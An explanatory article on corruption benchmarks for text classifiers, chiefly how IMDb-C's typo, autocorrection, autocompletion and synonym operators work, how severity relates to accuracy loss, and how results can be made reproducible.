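# Corruption benchmarks for text classifiers: how IMDb-C and similar test sets are built, and how accuracy under distribution shift is measured

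## What a corruption benchmark tests and where IMDb-C came from

A corruption benchmark is a test set for machine-learning classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. Its makers take an existing test set and damage the inputs by fixed rules that do not depend on the classifier being tested, leaving the labels unchanged. The main result is the drop in accuracy. A classifier that gets 88 of 100 clean inputs right, and 80 of the same 100 after the damage, has lost eight percentage points. Such benchmarks follow the example of ImageNet-C, which consists of photographs with artificial noise, blur and bad weather. IMDb-C, which dates from 2022, consists of film reviews with simulated typing and autocorrection mistakes.

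### Sentiment classification and the IMDb reviews

Sentiment classification is the task of judging from a text whether its writer thinks well or badly of something. A standard dataset for it comes from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), a website where users give films one to ten stars and write reviews. Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) introduced the dataset in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*. It has 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, with as many positive reviews as negative ones. They wanted to improve on an older collection of 2,000 reviews, in which they had found many correlations between training and test examples. Because reviews of the same film tend to agree, a classifier that has only learned which names go with high ratings can do well on further reviews of films it was trained on. To prevent this, they took at most 30 reviews of any film and put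 no film in both the training and test sets.

The labels come from the reviewers' star ratings. According to the dataset's README (Hugging Face, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*), reviews with four stars or fewer are negative, those with seven or more are positive, and those in between are left out of the labelled sets. The test set therefore holds mostly strong opinions, which affects how easily corruption can obscure a review's sentiment. For example, a review that calls a film dreadful in four places still reads as negative after a typo ruins one of them.

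Star ratings also produce some wrong labels, since a person can write a warm review and give it three stars. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used a program to flag suspicious labels in the IMDb test set, then had crowdworkers check them. *Annotation Error Detection* (2022) reports that they found a "non-negligible" number of errors. A classifier would therefore have to match some wrong labels to get a perfect score on the clean reviews.

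Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. For a classifier f and n reviews x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, it is the number of cases where f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, divided by n. On the full IMDb test set, one review changes accuracy by 0.004 percentage points. Because the classes are balanced, a program that always answers "positive" scores 50%, so a classifier that has lost all useful information about sentiment should score about 50%, not zero.

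### Kinds of distribution shift

Damaging the test set causes distribution shift, which means that texts x and labels y follow one probability distribution, p(x, y), in the training data and a different one, q(x, y), in the test data. The thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this definition too broad to be useful. It would cover a test set with every "positive" and "negative" label swapped, on which no classifier could reasonably be expected to do well. Narrower definitions split the probability into two factors and require one of them to be the same in both datasets.

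In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, which statisticians call covariates, changes from p(x) to q(x), but p(y | x) does not change, so the correct label for any given input stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested only on cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat".

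In label shift, p(x | y) p(y) becomes p(x | y) q(y). The class proportions change, but the distribution of reviews within each class stays the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, built a test set of this kind from IMDb by sampling 80% positive and 20% negative reviews. Label shift can change a classifier's accuracy even though the classifier and the texts stay the same. For example, a classifier that gets 90% of positive reviews and 80% of negative reviews right has an accuracy of 85% on a balanced test set and 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88% on the 80/20 set.

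*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that the two definitions can overlap, because covariate shift is usually defined without any assumption about the class proportions. If the text of every review unambiguously determined its label, the 80/20 set would satisfy both definitions.

Zhang and colleagues count corrupted reviews as covariate shift. For text, this assumes that corruption leaves the correct label unchanged. The benchmark's makers keep the original label without reading the corrupted text, so if a random edit turns "not good" into "now good", the label is wrong.

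Zhang and colleagues also classify adversarial examples and reviews from other sources as covariate shift, so readers can't tell from the term alone which kind of test is meant. An invented review makes the differences easier to see.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original, negative | The cast works hard, but the story is dull and the ending made me angry. |
| Corrupted | The cast words hard, but the store is dull and the enking made me angry. |
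| Adversarial | The cast works hard, but the story is muted and the ending made me angry. |
| Natural shift | Lovely kettle to look at. Leaked all over the counter the second time I used it. |

In the corrupted version, three of the fifteen words, chosen at random, have changed, a severity of about 0.2. The words "dull" and "angry", which express most of the reviewer's verdict, stayed the same, but another random draw might have changed both. Every classifier would receive this same text.

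The adversarial version differs from the original by one word, which an attack program found by searching. The program tries replacements, observes how the classifier's output changes, and keeps the ones that lower its confidence in "negative" until the answer flips. The word "muted" might have no effect on a different classifier. An example is adversarial because of how the edit was chosen, and you can't always recognise such an edit by looking at it. In a collection of short film reviews on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, the attack program TextBugger changed "drags" to "dargs" in one version of a review and "nicely performed" to "courteously performed" in another. Either edit could pass for a typing error or a poor translation.

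The kettle review is an unedited customer review, and its complaint depends on the word "leaked", which a classifier trained on film reviews is unlikely to have learned to treat as negative. The thesis distinguishes local shifts, which can be described as transformations of individual texts, from global shifts, which are hard to describe that way. Typos and adversarial edits are local shifts, while a move from film reviews to kettle reviews is a global one. The table has no row for label shift because it is a property of a whole test set and doesn't change the individual reviews.

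Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, use face recognition in an office to distinguish a new domain from an adversary. A colleague in a party costume presents the system with a new domain, while a colleague wearing a mask of somebody else's face is an adversary. By this comparison, a corruption benchmark tests how a classifier handles a new domain.

### The model: ImageNet-C

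Speech researchers had long tested their systems on noisy recordings. But in computer vision, robustness had come to mean mainly resistance to adversarial examples, and researchers who tested blur or noise each made their own images. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed one shared dataset to prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking".

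They started from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and applied 15 types of corruption from four families:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changes of brightness;
- digital: changes of contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. Mucsányi and colleagues count 50,000 validation images, so the full benchmark has 3.75 million images. Some of the corruptions are random, so the fog, for example, differs from one photograph to the next. But Hendrycks and Dietterich ran the random step once and published the results, so everyone who downloads the benchmark tests on identical images.

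Hendrycks and Dietterich also said that researchers should train on ordinary images and not on the 15 corruptions, because a model trained on the corruptions would look more robust than it is. Researchers who do train on them should say so. For tuning, Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions, one per family, that do not count towards the score.

They define corruption robustness as an average. For a set C of corruptions, it is the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over corruptions c drawn from C. Ideally, each corruption is drawn as often as it occurs in the real world. Adversarial robustness is the minimum probability that f(x + δ) = y over all changes δ smaller than some budget b. A classifier can do well on the average and badly on the minimum. The average is also easier to apply to text because, as the thesis points out, a "small change" is much harder to define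 for a sentence than for a photograph, where one can add a small number to every pixel.

Hendrycks and Dietterich score a classifier on one type of corruption by adding up its error rates at the five severities and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet, an older image classifier that serves as the baseline. The division keeps hard corruptions such as fog from outweighing easy ones such as brightness. The main score is the mean of the 15 ratios. A second score first subtracts each model's error rate on clean images, which can change the comparison. Suppose a new classifier has error rates of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%, and the baseline has 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80%. The sums are 200 and 300, a ratio of 67%, so the new classifier looks much more robust. If the clean error rates are 10% and 30%, subtracting them at each severity leaves 150 for both, a ratio of 100%. The new classifier makes fewer errors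 throughout, but corruption raises its error rate by the same amount as the baseline's.

Hendrycks and Dietterich argued that a gain across so many diverse corruptions should indicate robustness in general. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019), however, observes that ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no occlusions, translations or rotations, and proposes a different benchmark for that reason. The same objection applies to any list of corruptions, because the average result depends on which ones the list includes.

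### How IMDb-C came about

In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) replicated a study of DeepGini, a method by Feng and colleagues for deciding which test inputs to label first. Building a text benchmark was not their original aim. A deployed classifier receives unlabeled inputs, and people have to label them by hand before anyone can count the mistakes. DeepGini ranks the inputs by how uncertain the classifier's prediction is for each one, in the hope that the misclassified inputs will be near the top.

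Comparing rankings of this kind requires a test set on which the model makes many mistakes. Feng and colleagues had used adversarial examples. Weiss and Tonella thought this was unfair to rival methods, because an attack manipulates the same outputs that DeepGini uses to compute its ranking. They also doubted that results on adversarial examples would carry over to realistic inputs. They wanted shifted data that was "DNN-independent", meaning built without a deep neural network.

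Their replication covered four datasets. Corrupted versions already existed for two of them, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Weiss and Tonella knew of none for Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures) or IMDb, so they made both. They had substituted IMDb for one of the original image datasets to see whether the findings held for text.

Test sets of corrupted text existed before IMDb-C. *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* (2020) describes test sets with artificial spelling errors, noise and synonyms, meant to bring them closer to real-world data. Weiss and Tonella found no corrupted version of IMDb in the literature. Their program makes one by swapping in wrong autocorrections, wrong autocompletions and synonyms chosen without regard to context, and by adding single-letter typos. Their README, copied in Ecosyste.ms'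 *corrupted-text*, says the program is meant for "model-independent, commonplace corruptions", in contrast to worst-case adversarial ones.

Weiss and Tonella did not publish the corrupted reviews because the reviewers or IMDb hold the copyright. They instead published corrupted-text, a Python library that users run to generate the test set themselves. Users can choose the severity and apply the library to any English dataset. However, two laboratories that choose different severities or random seeds will get different test sets under the same name, so a score on IMDb-C means little without the settings. ImageNet-C avoids this problem because it is a fixed set of images. It also keeps its 15 corruptions separate, so readers can see which ones reduce accuracy, while IMDb-C mixes its four within each review.

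IMDb-C was still in use in 2026, when Zhang and colleagues chose it as their corrupted text dataset. They had few options in their own field, since 23 of the 26 earlier papers they surveyed on selecting test inputs used images and two used text.

In a test like IMDb-C, every corrupted review has a clean original with the same film, writer and opinion. If accuracy is lower on the corrupted set, the edits caused the drop, and anybody with the same program and settings can repeat the measurement. A drop on product reviews is harder to explain, because subject, length, vocabulary and rating habits all change at once.

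However, the finding applies only to those edits. It doesn't show how much damage an attacker could do, since random edits seldom land on the word whose change would hurt accuracy most. Nor does it cover changes the benchmark leaves out, such as missing words, slang or dictation errors, much as ImageNet-C left out rotations. It is also unclear how well the finding applies to ordinary typing. Weiss and Tonella call their corruptions realistic because real mistakes inspired them, but realism also depends on how often mistakes occur. The usage example in the README sets the severity at 0.5, which alters roughly every second word, an error rate few people reach when typing.

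## Generating IMDb-C step by step

The corrupted-text library takes a list of English texts and returns the same texts with some of their words changed. It receives neither the labels nor the classifier. Its README, in the copy on the software index Ecosyste.ms, describes two stages. The user first fits a "corruptor" to a base dataset, a collection of texts from which the library extracts the most common words. The user then passes it the texts to damage, and it proceeds as follows:

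1. It selects words at random. The severity, a number above 0 and no higher than 1, controls how many.
2. For each selected word, it picks one of four operators, which are rules for changing a word.
3. It replaces the word with the operator's output. No word goes through two operators.

The base dataset matters because two of the operators take their replacements from its common words. A corruptor fitted to film reviews, for example, will often substitute words like "acting" and "plot".

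### The four operators

Bad autocorrection replaces a word with a common word of similar spelling, as a phone keyboard does when it changes a correctly typed word. The library measures similarity by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one word into the other. "Story" and "store" are at distance 1 because they differ by one substitution. "Ending" and "sending" are also at distance 1 because they differ by one insertion, even though they don't have the same letter in any position. "Moving" and "boring" are at distance 2. So are "form" and "from", because swapping two neighbouring letters counts as two edits.

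To compute the distance, a program works up from the beginnings of the two words. Let d(i, j) be the distance between the first i letters of one word and the first j letters of the other. Then d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j, since the only way to get from nothing to j letters is to insert them all. Every other value is the smallest of three numbers:

- d(i−1, j) + 1, for a deletion;
- d(i, j−1) + 1, for an insertion;
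- d(i−1, j−1) + c, where c is 0 if the two letters match and 1 if they don't.

The last value is the distance between the whole words. The README and Weiss and Tonella both specify a "small" distance without giving a number. The cut-off affects the results, since a limit of 1 would prevent "moving" from becoming "boring".

Bad autocompletion replaces a word with a common word that has the same first three letters. For example, "performance" might become "perfect", as if the writer had typed "per" and accepted the wrong suggestion. If no common word has the same first three letters, the library tries a bad autocorrection instead. This must always happen with words of fewer than three letters, such as "a" and "is".

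The bad synonym operator uses a list from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. A word with several meanings belongs to several groups, and the library replaces words regardless of their meaning in the sentence. For example, WordNet puts "scene" in one group with "view" and "vista", and in another with "tantrum". Weiss and Tonella compare the results to word-by-word translation with a dictionary. Some replacements are harmless, such as "film" for "movie".

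The typo operator replaces one letter with another chosen at random. The choice doesn't depend on keyboard layout, so "thief" can become "thixf" as well as the more plausible "thirf".

Users can give each operator a weight that controls how often it applies. If the weights act as proportions, an operator with weight w is chosen in w/W of the draws, where W is the sum of all four weights. The autocompletion fallback then changes each operator's share of the changes made. If the weights are equal and half of the autocompletions find no match, autocompletion would account for 12.5% of the changes instead of 25%, and autocorrection for up to 37.5%. The README does not list the default weights, so anyone using them should find them in the code and report them.

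### An invented sentence at two severities

The following sentence has 20 words: "The plot starts slowly, but the last scene is moving and the actor gives a great performance as the thief." A severity of 0.2 changes four words, and a severity of 0.5 changes ten. The changes below are made-up examples that follow the library's rules, not output from the program.

| Operator | Changed at severity 0.2 | Also changed at severity 0.5 |
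|---|---|---|
| Bad autocorrection | plot → lot | great → treat, moving → loving |
| Bad autocompletion | performance → perfect | starts → stand, actor → action |
| Bad synonym | scene → tantrum | last → shoemaker's last |
| Typo | thief → thikf | slowly → slowvy |

At severity 0.2 the result is: "The lot starts slowly, but the last tantrum is moving and the actor gives a great perfect as the thikf." At 0.5 it is: "The lot stand slowvy, but the shoemaker's last tantrum is loving and the action gives a treat perfect as the thikf." (A shoemaker's last is a foot-shaped block for making shoes, and WordNet lists it as a synonym of the noun "last".)

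The first version still reads as praise because it keeps "moving" and "great". The second has lost both words, but a classifier might still classify it as positive because "loving", "treat" and "perfect" happened to replace other words. If "boring" had appeared instead of "loving", the review would criticise the scene but still have a positive label.

### Spelling checkers and tokenisers

Three of the four operators output real words. A dictionary-based spelling checker would flag "thikf" and "slowvy" in the second version and miss the other eight changes. With equal weights, typos make up about a quarter of all changes, so the checker would miss at least the other three quarters. It would also miss typos that produce real words, as when "but" becomes "bus".

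Finding the rest requires a program that considers the surrounding words. *Correcting the Autocorrect* (2020) describes a neural network trained to do this and tests it on corrupted Amazon reviews. The network restored "wive herb fingers" to "with her fingers" and "i booth hits" to "i bought this", but left "hot of style" unchanged. It often missed obvious errors when the wrong word was fairly common. IMDb-C has many errors of this kind because autocorrection and autocompletion only insert common words. A current language model would probably repair more of them, but a reader who sees "the lot starts slowly" has little reason to suspect anything worse than an odd choice of noun.

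The type of error also affects what the classifier receives. Classifiers work with numbers, so a tokeniser first splits the text into units and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A word-based tokeniser has one number for each word it knows and a single shared number for all others. It would give "thikf" the shared number, and the classifier would lose the word "thief". It would give "tantrum" its own number, and the classifier would process it as if the reviewer had written it. A typo therefore mostly removes evidence, while a wrong real word can also add false evidence. If the base dataset includes the classifier's training reviews, its common words will almost certainly be in the vocabulary.

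Subword tokenisers, which BERT and most later language models use, split an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces from their vocabulary. "Thikf", a misspelling of "thief", might become "thi", "k" and "f". The classifier then gets a number for every piece, but the pieces have little connection to the meaning of "thief". *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which tests language models on damaged text, describes its own spelling errors as preserving approximate word identity while "disrupting exact tokenisation". Wrong but real words cause no such disruption, because the tokeniser handles them like any other text.

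Typos also increase the number of subword units in a text. IMDb test reviews average 229 words, according to *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022). At severity 1 with equal weights, about 57 of those words would contain typos. If each typo turned one unit into three, the review would grow by 114 units. BERT accepts at most 512 units at a time, so the end of a long review could be cut off, and accuracy would fall for a reason unrelated to understanding misspelled words.

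### Why severity is only approximate

According to the README, severity only roughly matches the share of words changed, for two reasons. Some autocompletions fail, which lowers the share, and some synonyms consist of several words, which increases the total word count used to calculate the share.

If the library decides separately whether to change each word, the number of changed words will vary by chance between reviews. A 229-word review at severity 0.1 would have 23 changed words on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so most reviews of that length would have between 18 and 28. Across the 25,000 test reviews these differences almost cancel out, so a noticeable gap between the severity setting and the overall share of changed words must come from failed replacements or the counting method.

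Levenshtein distance, computed over words instead of letters, measures the changes better than a position-by-position comparison. Between the original sentence and the severity 0.5 version, the distance is ten edits (nine substitutions and one insertion), or 50% of the original 20 words. Comparing position by position gives 17 changed words, or 85%, because the inserted word "shoemaker's" moves every later word along by one place.

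*Scrambled text* (2024), which imitates the errors of software that reads scanned pages, reports both the target and observed error rates for its sample text. IMDb-C users could also measure the observed rate by comparing the corrupted reviews with the originals. The programs in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* even record the position of every word they change.

Severity also means different things in different studies, so their results can't be compared by severity without converting it first. In *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026), which corrupts IMDb reviews among other texts, the probability of changing a token is p(α) = α × p_max, where α is the severity and p_max is a fixed maximum. If p_max were 0.3, a severity of 0.5 would change 15% of the tokens, compared with about half of the words in IMDb-C. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* measures its rate in the units of each model's tokeniser,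 so the same rate can affect different numbers of words for different models. *Scrambled text* measures errors per character, so one wrong letter in every five-letter word is an error rate of 20%, even though every word has changed.

### Accuracy at each severity

The README includes accuracies for a "regular, simple transformer", a neural network that relates the words of a text to one another. The table adds the approximate number of words changed in an average review and the accuracy lost.

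| Severity | Words changed, of 229 | Accuracy | Total loss, in points | Loss per further tenth of the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | .87 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 23 | .81 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 69 | .78 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 115 | .75 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 160 | .71 | 16 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 206 | .66 | 21 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 229 | .64 | 23 | 2 |

Corrupting the first tenth of the words lowers accuracy by 6 points, and corrupting the other nine tenths lowers it by another 17, or about 1.9 points per tenth. The losses also speed up after severity 0.5. Accuracy falls by 6 points between severities 0.1 and 0.5 and by 9 points between 0.5 and 0.9. Rounding can't explain either difference, since it could change each loss by one point at most.

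The steep early drop in accuracy is surprising because light corruption seldom changes every word that expresses a reviewer's opinion. If a review has four such words, the chance that all four change at severity 0.1 is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, and the chance that at least two change is about 5%. At severity 0.5, these chances rise to about 6% and 69%. If accuracy depended only on how many opinion words survived, we would expect it to fall slowly at first and faster later.

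Accuracy may drop steeply at first because the classifier was barely right about some reviews. A mixed review might score just above the cut-off for "positive", and a few random changes would be enough to push it below. Once those reviews are misclassified, accuracy can fall further only if the classifier also gets clearer reviews wrong, which would take more corruption. Checking this would require the classifier's confidence in each review, but the README gives only overall accuracy.

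Another possibility is that the library changes more than the selected words. It has to split each review into words and rejoin them, which might alter punctuation, capital letters or line breaks throughout the text. The clean score comes from the original test set, which did not go through the library, so any such side effect would appear in full at severity 0.1 and add little at higher severities. Extending a straight line through the scores at 1 and 0.1 back to severity 0 gives about 83%, four points below the actual clean score. A run at a severity close to zero, such as 0.001, would show how much of that gap comes from processing alone. Without such a run, the 6-point drop is not a safe estimate of how much typing errors reduce accuracy.

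Accuracy at severity 1 is still 14 points above the 50% expected from guessing, so the reviews keep some of their meaning even though the library tries to change every word. Some attempts fail, and some replacements preserve the opinion. For example, autocompletion might turn "enjoyed" into "enjoyable", or "movie" might become "film".

All these figures come from one kind of model, and the README gives a single accuracy for each severity, with no range over repeated runs. Weiss and Tonella trained 100 models for each dataset in their main experiments because randomness in training can affect the results. Small differences between neighbouring severities might therefore change with another model or seed.

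### A benchmark released as a program

Weiss and Tonella released a program both because of copyright and to let users adjust the severity. They released their corrupted clothing pictures, by contrast, as a finished dataset on Hugging Face. With an adjustable severity, researchers can draw a curve like the one above and lower the setting to match the error rate they expect in practice. The drawback is that "IMDb-C" refers to a large family of test sets.

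Published results show how much this matters. Weiss and Tonella's transformers averaged 83.72% accuracy on the clean reviews and 80.28% when an equal number of corrupted reviews was added, which implies about 76.8% on the corrupted half, a loss of 7 points. Zhang and colleagues also describe their IMDb-C test set as half clean and half corrupted. Their transformer scored 87.57% on clean reviews and 74.99% on the mixture, which implies about 62.4% on the corrupted half. That loss of 25 points is larger than the one reported in the README for severity 1.

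Neither paper gives the severity in its account of how the test set was made, so a reader can't tell whether the second model was more fragile or its reviews were more heavily corrupted. The 74.99% figure is also almost exactly the README's accuracy for a fully corrupted test set at severity 0.5, the setting in the library's usage example. It may have come from such a set rather than from a mixture.

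To make a score repeatable, a user has to record at least five things:

- the severity;
- the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices;
- the operator weights, including the defaults if the user did not change them;
- the base dataset;
- the version of the library.

Ecosyste.ms lists only one release so far, version 0.2.0, from 20 April 2022. The repository's last recorded update came six days later, so a copy downloaded from it may differ from the packaged release.

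The same seed may not always produce identical text. The package requires version 0.7 of polyleven, which computes Levenshtein distances, but accepts any version of the numerical library numpy from 1.16.4 onwards. If the random choices come from numpy, a later version could produce a different sequence from the same seed. The order of the reviews may also matter, because the random choices for one review can depend on how many the program has already made. Corrupting only the first 1,000 reviews, or shuffling them first, may therefore produce different errors.

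A checksum would detect all of these problems. It is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one letter of the file does. Two laboratories with the same checksum have the same corrupted reviews, and they can compare checksums without sharing copyrighted text. Putting the setting in the dataset's name also helps. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) does this with nine noisy copies of IMDb, labelled by noise level from 2.5 to 22.5.

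The usage example in the README sets the seed to 1 and fits the corruptor to the training and test reviews together. Using test data to prepare a model is normally a serious mistake, because the model can then do better on the test than it would on new data. Here the test reviews influence only the list of common words. The classifier doesn't learn from that list, and the corruptor never receives the labels, so this gives the classifier no direct advantage.

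Because the list of common words depends partly on the test set, adding or removing test reviews may change the replacements in all the others. The problem is more serious if a researcher uses the same corruptor on training reviews to make a classifier more robust, because information about which words are common in the test set then reaches the classifier through its training data. The effect is probably small, since 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews on similar subjects will have nearly the same common words. Fitting the corruptor to the training reviews alone avoids both problems and keeps the list the same for any test set. The README also advises fitting on a smaller subset when the dataset is large, because fitting takes a while, and anyone who does so needs to record which subset they used.

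Few people seem to have examined the program closely. Its August 2025 record on Ecosyste.ms lists 49 downloads in a month, and nobody had reported a problem in the repository. Anyone who relies on IMDb-C should therefore read a sample of its corrupted reviews before testing anything on them.

### AGNews-C and DBPedia-C

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) later used the same four operators to make two more test sets for *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, where they needed corrupted text to evaluate a method for deciding which test inputs to label first. AGNews-C is made from AG News, which has 120,000 training and 7,600 test news items in four categories. DBPedia-C is made from DBPedia, which has 560,000 training and 70,000 test descriptions from Wikipedia in 14 categories. Each item in both collections has a title and a text.

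Both tasks classify texts by subject, so the operators damage them differently than they damage reviews. A news item about football may name teams, players and competitions, any of which would reveal its category. Names are often too rare to be on a list of common words, so an autocorrection or autocompletion applied to one will replace it with a common word. Changing "great" to "treat", however, would hardly matter. A classifier that lost five points on both AGNews-C and IMDb-C would therefore not necessarily be equally robust on the two tasks.

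The classifiers were BERT models with clean accuracies of 93.45% on AG News and 99.03% on DBPedia. Li and colleagues used the corrupted sets to compare orderings of test inputs, so their main results are scores for those orderings rather than accuracies on corrupted text. Their description of the two datasets lists the operators but not the severity, seed or weights. They did publish the datasets on Zenodo, a research data archive, so other researchers can test on identical text and estimate the severity by comparing each corrupted item with its original.

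## Choosing another kind of corruption

IMDb-C mostly replaces whole words, chosen at random, following rules that Weiss and Tonella invented. Each user generates the corrupted text on their own computer. The builder of a new benchmark could instead change single letters, choose the words that matter most to a review's verdict, copy mistakes that people have made, or publish finished files. The right combination depends on where the classifier will get its text.

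### Letter edits in fixed files

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, built a test set called FineWeb10B-C to compare Muon and Adam, two procedures for adjusting a neural network's weights during training. They took web text on which the models had not trained and damaged it with four operations, shown here on the word "thief":

- swap exchanges two neighbouring letters inside the word ("theif");
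- drop removes a letter from inside the word ("thef");
- add inserts a random letter inside the word ("thiqef");
- keyboard replaces a letter with one next to it on a QWERTY keyboard ("thoef").

Each operation has five severities, which makes 20 corrupted versions of the text. Ruan and colleagues generated the files once, so every model receives the same errors, as with ImageNet-C. They don't give an error rate for any severity, so a reader would have to compare the files with the originals to find out how common the typos are.

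Their models predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) instead of sorting texts into categories, so they are scored by perplexity, where lower is better. For N tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/40 would have a perplexity of 40. The table shows results for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, averaged over the five severities.

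| Operation | Trained with Adam | Trained with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Add | 41.05 | 39.15 |
| Keyboard | 40.02 | 38.21 |
| Swap | 39.77 | 37.92 |
| Drop | 37.97 | 36.26 |

Perplexity needs no labels, so nobody has to check whether an edit has changed the right answer. But it also penalises a model for failing to predict the typos, which are partly random. That may explain the order of the rows, since an added letter could be any of 26, a neighbouring key is one of a few, and a dropped letter adds no new character. Muon's perplexity is between 4.5 and 4.7% lower in every row. A model that was slightly better at predicting all web text would produce the same pattern, so these figures alone don't separate robustness from general quality.

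A sentiment benchmark could use the same four letter edits and measure accuracy instead. The edits need no dictionary or list of synonyms, and a person can usually guess the original word, so the label is likely to stay correct. However, most of them produce non-words, so the test will overstate the loss of accuracy for a company that runs a spelling checker before its classifier.

With fixed files, users don't have to record seeds and library versions. The files also keep the operations separate, which matters because one classifier can beat another on swapped letters and lose to it on synonyms. However, a single set of files contains only one draw of random errors, so users can't tell how much the score would change with another draw. A builder can avoid this by publishing several sets made with different seeds. Files on the public web may also end up in the training data of later language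 models, which a builder can avoid by letting users generate a fresh set.

### Random words or important words

Most words in a film review have little to do with the verdict, so random edits often don't reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions*, Desai and colleagues at IBM Research compared the effects of corrupting random words and corrupting words that mattered to the classifier. They found the important words with LIME, which removes different words from many copies of a text and uses the classifier's output for each copy to estimate how much each word contributed.

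They tested two classifiers. FastText is a small, fast program that mostly ignores word order, and the Bi-LSTM is a neural network that processes a text in both directions. The texts came from four datasets: SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews), IMDb, Yelp (reviews of businesses) and DBpedia.

Before corrupting any text, Desai and colleagues checked LIME's rankings by deleting words. They removed up to eight words from each text, either those LIME ranked highest or words chosen at random, excluding common words such as "the" from both selections. The table gives the accuracy lost after eight deletions, in percentage points, compared with the full clean test set.

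| Dataset | Share of an average text deleted | FastText, random | FastText, LIME | Bi-LSTM, random | Bi-LSTM, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 44% | 10.3 | 15.3 | 13.3 | 19.5 |
| DBpedia | 16% | 7.5 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 12.5 |
| Yelp | 6% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 9.1 |
| IMDb | 3% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 9.3 |

On IMDb, deleting eight words chosen with LIME lowered the Bi-LSTM's accuracy more than four times as much as deleting eight random ones, although eight words are only about 3% of a review. For FastText, the choice of words hardly mattered on IMDb, and on DBpedia random deletions lowered accuracy slightly more. Perhaps FastText relies on so many words that no eight of them matter much, or perhaps LIME ranks words poorly for it. Desai and colleagues call the difference between the two deletion methods significant on SST-2 and minor on the other datasets. That is true of FastText, but the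 Bi-LSTM's gap is 6.2 points on SST-2 and between 6.6 and 8.5 on the others.

The losses are less certain than the gaps between the two kinds of deletion. Desai and colleagues skipped any text for which LIME's list had fewer than eight usable words, so the clean score covers some texts that the scores after deletion don't. This must affect SST-2 most, since its sentences average 18 words. They tested both kinds of deletion on the same texts, so the comparison between them is sound.

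They then damaged the chosen words instead of deleting them, using three methods:

- spelling errors, such as missing letters, neighbouring keys and "their" for "there";
- noise, such as symbols, stray spaces and emojis;
- synonyms from WordNet.

With eight words damaged, accuracy on SST-2 fell by up to 11.1 points for FastText and 37.9 for the Bi-LSTM. The larger drop would leave the Bi-LSTM at 51.6%, barely better than guessing, and is almost twice its drop when the words were missing. Damaged words therefore seem to have pushed it toward wrong answers as well as removing evidence. Few people misspell eight words in an 18-word sentence, so these results don't predict how much accuracy would fall with ordinary spelling mistakes.

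Replacing words with synonyms harmed accuracy the least. The Bi-LSTM's accuracy on SST-2 even rose by 4.8 points as more words were replaced, which Desai and colleagues attribute to synonyms that expressed the sentiment more clearly. Another possible explanation is that the test skips the shortest sentences as the number of words to replace increases.

LIME's ranking depends on the classifier, so each classifier gets its own test set, and the scores of two classifiers aren't measured on the same text. The edits fall between corruptions in the strict sense and a full adversarial attack, in which the program would keep trying edits until the classifier's answer changes. This targeting is most useful for finding out whether one classifier relies on a handful of words. It also takes a lot of computation. At the setting Desai and colleagues used, LIME makes 750 altered copies of each text, which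 comes to almost 19 million classifier runs for the IMDb test set.

WildNLP, a toolkit from 2019, has an option that takes less work. It picks words from a published list of positive and negative words and replaces one letter in some of them with a character such as an asterisk, so "dreadful" might become "dre*dful". The list doesn't depend on any classifier, so every classifier can receive the same text. But the method only suits sentiment classification, and it misses words that indicate an opinion but aren't on the list, such as "refund".

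### Errors from real typing

Real typing errors are less even than the random letters that IMDb-C's typo operator inserts, and researchers have measured them in several ways.

Baba and Suzuki (2012), in *How Are Spelling Errors Generated and Corrected?*, paid people online to write about pictures and logged every keystroke. Whenever a writer used the backspace key, the log preserved both the mistake and the correction. They collected 44,104 English pairs this way and compared them with 10,608 common misspellings from two websites. Substituted letters were the most common error among the mistakes people corrected while typing, while missing letters were the most common in the websites' lists. Errors in the listed misspellings also tended to occur in the middle of words, involve doubled letters ("tomorow") and confuse one vowel with another ("visable"). Writers apparently notice a wrong consonant,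 as in "eazy", more easily.

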